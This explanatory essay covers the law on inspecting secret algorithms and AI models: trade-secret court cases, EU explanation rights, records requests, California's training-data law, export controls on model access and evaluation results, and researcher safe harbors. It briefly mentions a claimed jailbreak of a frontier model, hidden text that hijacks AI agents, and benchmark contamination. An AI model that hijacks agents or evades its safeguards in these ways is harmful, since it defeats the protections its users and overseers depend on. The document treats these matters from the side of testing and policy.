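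Eric Loomis won almost nothing when he challenged the use of a secret risk-scoring formula in his sentencing in Wisconsin. He had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not contest the program's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighed its inputs.

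In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence after the trial judge had considered scores from a computer program. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including that its maker had not disclosed how it calculated the scores. But a flawed formula can still produce an inaccurate score when the defendant's age and criminal record are entered correctly, and a warning to the judge does not help the defendant find the flaw.

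Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district rated them by their students' test results using EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS, and relied on the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its equations and code secret from both the teachers and the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Even a known mistake was hard to fix, since recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

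The judge did not think the teachers were entitled to the code. If the district could not use a secret program fairly, he wrote, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify, but the settlement did not open the software to inspection. The same remedy would be little help to someone who wants to examine a private company's chatbot, because the constitutional right to fair procedure applies to governments.

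### The DNA software in *Pickett*

Corey Pickett, whom New Jersey prosecutors charged with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, won access to the DNA analysis software itself. Some of the DNA on a revolver and a ski mask was too scarce or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the state sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, compares the probability of the evidence if the suspect's DNA is in the sample with the probability if an unrelated person's DNA is there instead. The program linked Pickett to both items.

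Before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the state's expert, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code and the records of bugs and changes. Perlin said that the code was a trade secret and that studies had already shown the program to be reliable. The trial judge refused the request, but New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, the judges came close to finding that intellectual property law had come to govern inspection by accident when they wrote that it "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from people facing prosecution.

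The right they recognised is limited. It applies when the state relies on novel software of this kind and the defence wants to challenge its reliability at a hearing before trial. The defendant has to show a particular need, and a judge considers:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how the court can protect the company's property; and
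- anything else particular to the case.

Eighteen courts had already refused to allow independent evaluation of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges were not persuaded by this, because many of those decisions depended on a single Pennsylvania ruling from 2012, *Commonwealth v. Foley*. The Pennsylvania court had relied on two published studies without mentioning that Perlin had taken part in both. By 2021 there were 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. None of the studies had examined whether the code correctly implemented its intended method.

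Some of the court's evidence about software errors was disputed. The court cited a breathalyser whose code was found to have significant errors after New Jersey's highest court ordered the code released in 2008. It also cited faults in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but STRmix (2021) called the court's comments about its program incorrect. According to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021), the prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had relied on incorrect information.

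### Wexler's argument and the reply

The law professor Rebecca Wexler had argued more broadly, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases at all. She found little history behind it. A California appeals court was probably the first to uphold one in a criminal case, in 2015, when another murder defendant asked for TrueAllele's code. The privilege also requires defendants to explain why they need material they have not seen.

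Wexler thought companies had little need for a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because a judge can order the defence not to share what it learns. Trade secret law normally stops rivals from taking a business's ideas, but the privilege also keeps those ideas from a defendant who has no plan to compete. *Pickett* does not go as far as Wexler, because the defendant still has to prove a particular need for the information.

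Defenders of trade secrecy reply that companies invest in software because they can keep the results to themselves, and that disclosure cannot be undone. Perlin told the court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for his code. The judges in *Foley* also worried about how disclosure would affect the company's market.

Defenders of secrecy add that reading code is a poor way to test it. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an expert witness for TrueAllele asks why anyone would read source code for ten years when they could run the program on data. He ran five publicly available programs on the evidence from one case, and all of them connected the defendant to the gun, but the strength of the match ranged from about 1,700 to about 17 trillion. The programs' agreement supports the conclusion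 that the DNA was the defendant's. The ten-billion-fold spread is a reason to examine how each program calculates its result, though some of the spread may come from how well each one uses the data.

The investment argument is much stronger against publishing code than against showing it to an expert who must keep it confidential. The argument is also stronger for the weights of a leading AI model than for DNA software, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model immediately. This risk justifies strict security around the weights, but not refusing to show anyone the test records.

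### What confidential review costs an inspector

A protective order is a court order that lets certain people see confidential material, with penalties if they misuse it. Both sides in *Pickett* agreed that there should be one but disagreed on its terms, and their differences show how a company can offer access that is nearly useless.

| Term | What the prosecution offered | What the defence proposed |
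|---|---|---|
| Where the expert works | At the prosecutor's office, under supervision | At a stand-alone computer that Cybergenetics supplies |
| What the expert may record | Handwritten notes only | Notes, plus extracts and screenshots for a report |
| Who may not see the code | The state had dropped its conditions on the expert's qualifications | Anyone with a commercial or employment interest in competing software |
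| What happens after a breach | Automatic liability of $1 million, even for negligence, with $3 million of insurance required | Civil and criminal penalties for a wilful breach |

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin had argued against access by estimating that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it all. The judges treated that estimate as proof that reading the code and taking handwritten notes was not enough. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, wanted to run the program as well as read its code, and he doubted that any expert would accept the financial risk. The court left the details to the trial judge, but pointed out that a model order for patent cases in northern California sets no automatic penalty and lets experts print parts of the code.

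Even the defence's version would have kept an inspector from publishing. It allowed the material to be used only to prepare Pickett's defence, and it put filings containing the material under seal. An expert who found a serious bug could have told the judge, but not another defendant convicted partly on the same program's results.

The same problem had already arisen in New York, where the city's medical examiner had used a program called FST in thousands of cases. Adams examined its code under a protective order and found that it did not use the method the laboratory had tested. The public could not read the code until 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica asked a federal judge to lift the order. By then the laboratory had replaced the program.

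Inspectors who work by invitation can face a similar restriction under the terms they accept, as the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach did. Researchers have the most bargaining power before they sign, and can use it to ask for the right to describe a fault and its effects without revealing the code behind it.

### A secret goes to the judge in Vienna

European data protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions that affect them, and a claim of secrecy cannot defeat that right outright. An Austrian phone company refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it gave her information that suggested her credit was good and said that trade secrets excused it from telling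 her more.

An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, so she sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a year's worth of scores calculated in the same way, so that she could check the result. The court asked the EU's highest court whether the law required that much disclosure.

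In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The agency might instead tell her how different personal details would have changed the result. If it believes the explanation contains a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. The ruling also set aside an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

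Under the decision, the company no longer makes the final judgment about secrecy. The decision helps researchers less, because the right to an explanation belongs to the person whose data the company used, and the explanation one customer receives does not show whether a system treats women worse than men. Mondaq expects more disputes about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities. Officials who see the secret must keep it, so a regulator may be able to read a developer's records without being free to publish them. The same is largely true in the United States, where federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

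### Asking the government for its records

Anyone can ask a public body for records about an AI system it uses. The federal Freedom of Information Act of 1966 exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has received from a business. Many courts used to require evidence that releasing commercial information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in 2019, in a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual shops received from food stamps. Commercial information now qualifies as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. Software vendors can usually meet that condition.

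State laws have similar exemptions. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests to public bodies in 23 states about programs that predict things like crime and child abuse. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both its formula and substantial detail about how the formula was developed. Secrecy was one obstacle, and another was that many public bodies had never obtained the relevant documents from their vendors. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also exempts trade secrets, but the public body must weigh the public interest in releasing them.

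Researchers can sometimes test a system without seeing its formula if they can get its results. In 2016 ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and others could examine the dispute themselves because ProPublica released its data. Loomis, who had only his own scores, could not have run such a test.

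### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

Legislatures can also order companies to publish information, and xAI is now arguing that the Constitution protects its secrets from such an order. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must address, including the data's sources and quantity, whether it includes personal information, and how the developer cleaned it.

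xAI sued three days before that date. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that a trade secret can be property. The outcome of such a claim depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably have expected confidentiality when it developed the information. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that the law's reach back to 2022 may help xAI here. An appeals court in Boston accepted a similar argument in 2002, when Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand.

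xAI's difficulty is that it has not identified a secret it would lose. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but PPC Land explains that xAI had written about AI companies in general, without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepts these, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces anyone to give away anything valuable. xAI has answered that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

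The company also says the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Bernal thought this claim had a "distinct possibility" of success, but was not likely to succeed. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and states can regulate commercial speech more easily. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling for xAI on this claim could undo transparency rules that have nothing to do with training data. Some of those rules, such as California's SB 53, let developers black out trade secrets, which would answer the property claim but not the speech claim.

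The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The trial court has paused the case, but developers must still publish summaries of their training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers told the appeals court that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination". This happens when a model has already seen a test's questions and so scores better than it should. The summaries published so far would rarely expose it. For example, OpenAI's lists broad categories, such as public material and data from partners, and gives about 2018 as the start of collection, so an inspector cannot tell from it whether a particular test was in the training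 data.

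## Export law: who may see model weights and dangerous-capability results

A developer may need the government's permission to show its model to an outside tester if the tester is foreign. American export law covers knowledge as well as goods, so an engineer can export something by explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office. This matters for AI testing because many researchers in American laboratories are foreign nationals, and one of the main institutes testing leading models belongs to the British government.

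### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, the export rules that matter most for AI. They apply to dual-use goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The State Department has stricter rules for weapons and related technical data, and the Department of Energy controls nuclear know-how.

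BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each entry a classification number, which determines the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. Exporters can send unlisted items to most of the world without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations or weapons programmes. BIS can also write to a company to require a licence for an item it could previously export without one. According to Lawfare, such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the usual public comment period.

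A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Letting someone inspect an item counts as release if the inspection reveals the technology. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. British and EU export rules generally apply only when technology crosses a border, so a laboratory in London can normally show its work to an Indian employee without a licence.

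Two exclusions exempt most academic work in the United States from export controls. BIS does not control information published without restrictions on who may have it, and posting it on the internet counts as publishing it. BIS also does not control the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

A confidentiality agreement meant to protect a developer's trade secrets can inadvertently cause an inspector to lose the second exclusion, which covers fundamental research. Her results still qualify if the developer may only check her draft for its own confidential information. If the developer can veto publication, her results may not qualify, and she might then need a licence to discuss controlled findings with a foreign colleague.

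### Model weights: a control that never took effect

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added an export control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, with easier terms for organisations based in closely allied countries, including Britain.

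Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies had 120 days to prepare. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote use of advanced chips.

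The Commerce list currently has no entry specifically for the weights of general AI models. A developer can therefore normally give them to a British or Indian tester without a licence, though not to one in an embargoed country or at a blacklisted organisation. Anyone may download weights that a developer has published. The developer might still need a licence to share other material, such as controlled technical documents about its chips.

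Testing over the internet seemed even less likely to count as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's long-held position that foreigners could remotely use software hosted by a company on an American server without causing an export, provided they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. By that reasoning, a researcher in Paris who sends prompts to Claude receives some text but no software.

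### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that contradicted this understanding. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two were the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group. The law firm describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

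An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem.

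Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and open process. It said the order covered its own foreign employees and that, to be sure of complying, it had to shut off both models for everyone.

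A test result prompted the order, which then stopped most other people from repeating the test. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the order barred foreign governments along with everyone else abroad. The Next Web (2026) reports that NATO and European research institutions lost access without notice. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been in talks about using Mythos only days earlier. Downing Street asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance".

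Lawyers doubted that using a model amounts to an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers the argument that a model might release controlled technology to the user in its answers. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, and BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release. The essay suggests that Commerce could have avoided this problem by adding the models to its control list. That would have given the order a firmer basis and made it easier for testers to see which models the rules covered.

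Commerce's legal authority also suited the case poorly. Just Security notes that the department had regularly used "is informed" letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. Officials plainly meant to restrict the two models for users in general, but the order's effect on safety testers looks closer to an accident, because the official explanations concerned foreign misuse and not what testers might find.

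The order was also hard to reconcile with an executive order the White House had issued earlier that month, which ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the controls amounted to licensing.

The Commerce Department first eased its controls by letting a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, as Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*.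 A foreign tester could therefore need official approval even where no formal order applied.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and the episode partly supports this. A hosted model does have a chokepoint, as Anthropic showed by cutting off every customer by midnight. But the company could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so the control also stopped domestic research.

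British testers had more trouble getting access to models in the autumn, though it is not clear that export law was the reason. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models but reversed that decision in October, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The institute had no legal right of access that it could enforce against the companies or the White House.

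### Sharing the results of weapons tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. If it can, the test transcript may contain information that export law restricts. Whether a tester may share her results depends on how much of that information they include.

| What she wants to show a foreign colleague | Likely position under US law |
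|---|---|
| The share of questions the model answered correctly | No licence, because a score does not explain how to make anything |
| Answers that repeat published science | Usually outside the export rules |
| Unpublished instructions for producing a listed pathogen or toxin | Licence needed for colleagues from many countries, though often not from close allies |
| Unpublished technical data about a military weapon | State Department approval usually needed, even for allies |
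| Details of nuclear weapon design | Closed to anyone without clearance, including Americans |

The second and third rows can be hard to tell apart. A model may combine facts from twenty published papers into a procedure that appears in none of them, and that combination may not be public. A tester without specialist training may not recognise which parts matter, so she may have to treat the whole transcript as controlled until an expert has read it.

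Because the Commerce rules do not control published information, they can restrict a tester who shows a transcript privately to a foreign expert more than one who posts it publicly. This burdens responsible testers, who will not post instructions for making a toxin. The State Department's rules are stricter about publishing technical data without permission.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing for something less dangerous. Nathaniel Li and colleagues built *WMDP* (2024), a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed sensitive information before releasing the questions. Researchers of any nationality can use them. But the questions measure knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one, so a high score is only indirect evidence of danger.

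Nuclear secrecy law goes further than export law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret without anyone having to classify it, and the government has applied the law to people who never saw a classified document. In 1979 it obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the law applied to such an article.

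On the government's view, a language model could presumably generate Restricted Data too, so a tester without a clearance could elicit a nuclear secret she is not allowed to read. Anthropic has instead worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads and whose experts have tested Claude in a classified setting since 2024. They later developed a classifier to detect worrying nuclear conversations. This is a sensible way to get expert testing, but outsiders cannot check the questions or the answers. A 1958 defence agreement lets the United States share some nuclear weapons information with British officials, which gives them a legal route to such information that a university researcher lacks.

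### Renting chips abroad

An evaluator who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Until November 2026, American export law restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not stop them from renting the same chips in a third country. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export of the hardware.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain organisations. These organisations have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. It states in a press release, *BIS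 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Most tests of a finished model need far fewer chips.

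The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it does not target a British university that rents chips in Malaysia to test a model, even if the researcher doing the work is Chinese. The rule could affect an evaluator based in Beijing. Even if she needs only eight chips, the data centre may have to count her use together with that of its other Chinese customers, including large developers, and might find it simpler to turn her away.

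The exception BIS highlights is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. It offers no similar exception for research or safety evaluation. BIS may not have considered evaluators, since its explanation concerns training and running advanced models for military and intelligence purposes. Evaluators could ask for an exception in comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. An exception for all "evaluation" might be easy to abuse, because companies constantly evaluate the models they are training.

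The rule may also affect institutes that want to own their chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A public testing institute in Singapore would not qualify for that exclusion. Small customers elsewhere can expect more questions about their ownership, because data centres have to check it.

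### When encryption counted as a munition

Export law had already hampered research on a civilian technology, encryption, in the 1990s. For most of the Cold War, the main users of strong encryption were armies and spies, and the State Department controlled it as a munition. By the 1990s, banks and shoppers needed it too. The rules took little account of how software spreads. In 1994 the department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a book with encryption code printed in it but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

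In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper explaining it. The department classed the program as a munition, and at first seemed to class the paper as one too. To publish, he would have had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence.

Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December she found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

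President Clinton had meanwhile ordered most civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Bernstein still needed a licence to post his code online, but now from Commerce. Patel ruled against the new system in 1997, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed two to one in May 1999. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

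The panel's decision is not binding today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, but Commerce relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. People could now post encryption source code publicly if they notified the government, and companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a single review. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's suit in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him. The Sixth Circuit did hold in another case, in 2000, that the First Amendment protects source code.

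The controls had weakened security while they lasted. To sell abroad, American companies made versions of their software with short, easily guessed encryption keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the encryption in the international version of Netscape's browser in eight days. Some websites still supported the weak keys twenty years later, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers use them.

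The reasoning in Bernstein would help some AI inspectors more than others. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, and it did not extend its reasoning to all software. A researcher who publishes a paper, a test script or a jailbreak prompt communicates with readers in the same way. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read for ideas, so a court might protect them less.

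### The control on intrusion software

The second unintended restriction came from controls on spyware. European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against activists and journalists. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict such sales. The group cannot make law, so each member has to write the controls into its own rules.

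The members defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes data or makes the machine run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They hoped this would spare people with infected computers, who might otherwise have exported the software by crossing a border with a laptop.

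The word "technology" caused much of the trouble. To fix a flaw, a software company often needs to see an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and learn how it works. A researcher who explains this may be sharing technology for developing intrusion software, and her explanation can be the same one a spyware maker would buy.

BIS published its draft of the American rule in May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and BIS planned to refuse most exports of products that included exploits for undisclosed flaws. BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Under the deemed-export rule, a company might have needed a licence before a security engineer in California could describe a flaw to an Indian colleague in the same office.

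Other countries had already adopted the control, and it had changed some plans. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version. Grant Willcox, a British student, left some exploits out of his published dissertation and named the arrangement as one of his reasons. He had less reason to exaggerate than companies that sell security products, which had a commercial interest in objecting.

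BIS never adopted the 2015 draft. The United States asked the other members to reopen the text and brought security researchers into the negotiations. The members made only minor changes in 2016, but in December 2017 they agreed that the control on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". This let people report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or help respond to an attack, without a licence. Commerce put the revised control into effect in March 2022 and added an exception for most other exchanges with people outside a group of higher-risk countries.

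These exemptions now matter to people who test AI models for hacking ability. An ordinary jailbreak that produces offensive text is not intrusion software, because it does not take data or make a computer run outside instructions. But if a model writes a working exploit during a test, the tester may have technology that the control covers. She can send it to the company whose software has the flaw. Sending it to a second evaluator abroad to confirm the result is not reporting the flaw to someone who will fix it, so for that she has to rely on the Commerce exception, which is much narrower for colleagues in China or Russia.

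## Getting permission to test, with one project worked through

The safest way to deal with most of these laws is to get the provider's permission. A tester who has it does not breach the contract or access the provider's computers without authorization, and she can bypass a digital lock if the provider owns the copyright in what the lock protects. Providers offer permission in several forms, but most cover less than a researcher might expect.

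### What developers offer

Researcher access programmes mostly provide money, which helps researchers who cannot afford a permitted test but does not authorise tests that a company's policies forbid. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, and reviews applications once a quarter. It lists fairness among the subjects it wants studied. Grant holders must still follow its usage policies, and if OpenAI suspends them during safety research, they can only appeal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) describes a similar programme at Anthropic, with about $1,000 in credits and the standard usage policies still in force.

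A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, and its rules usually authorise them to look. OpenAI (2026) opened one in March for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks someone's AI agent. The program excludes jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. It doesn't list bias, though OpenAI may pay for an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. A finding that a model scores women's résumés slightly lower on average, over thousands of comparisons, would rarely come with such a fix.

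Anthropic's public bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and other problems with its models' answers, which people can report by email. Participants must not tell anyone about a flaw until Anthropic gives them written permission. The company says it only wants to coordinate timing, but its policy sets no deadline for giving that permission. Some bounties do cover model behaviour. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* describes one for IBM's Granite models that is open to invited researchers.

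Many bounties also restrict the scripts that a large study needs. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) examined 590 programmes on HackerOne's platform. Of these, 131 banned automated tools, 198 discouraged or limited them, and only two explicitly allowed them. The other 259 did not mention them. pwnkit, which develops an automated hacking tool, sorted the policies by keyword search, so the counts are approximate.

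A contracted evaluation can offer much deeper access, sometimes before a model's release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic's outside evaluators use API settings that prevent the company from storing their prompts. A developer that keeps the test questions could train its next model to answer them. But the developer chooses the evaluator and often the subject. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI commissions work from its own network of outside testers, some of whom may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

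### Testing without the developer's help

Researchers can avoid asking for access by downloading a model's weights. Nobody can then suspend their account or change the model halfway through the study. In mid-2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had published the weights of their leading models, while Google and xAI had published those of less advanced models. The licence may still impose conditions. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

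A substitute's main weakness is that it is a different product. A company that sells a hiring tool adds its own instructions, filters and scoring rules to the underlying model, and any of these could introduce or remove a bias.

People who already use a product can also donate copies of what it showed them, as the Ad Observatory's volunteers did. This lowers the researcher's risk under computer fraud law, but the volunteers are still bound by their own contracts, and the company can close their accounts. With donated data, it is easier to show that two groups get different results than to explain why, because real people differ in many ways at once.

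Redesigning the test usually means the lowest legal fees and the shortest wait. A researcher can register under her own name, use the API or ask fewer questions, but each change may make the test less like an ordinary person's use of the product.

### The safe harbor that researchers proposed

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make a standing promise to everyone who tests their systems in good faith. They called it a safe harbor, with a legal part and a technical part.

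Under the legal half, a developer promises not to sue or threaten researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The developer treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under section 1201 and waives any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sues, the developer will take steps to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The promise extends to any flaw in the system, including outputs that the usage policy prohibits, so it would cover tests for bias.

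A developer could keep that promise and still close the researcher's account. The technical half therefore commits the developer to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and to restore accounts it penalised by mistake. The developer also may not limit research merely because the results could hurt the company.

The proposal offers two ways to separate researchers from attackers. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them access through traceable API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a developer could let people it has suspended appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent review. Vetting prevents interruptions, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company might pick only a few partners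 and leave out its critics. An appeal is open to more people, but the developer may have changed the model by the time the researcher regains access.

In return, researchers must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must also avoid disrupting the service and stop if they come across other people's data.

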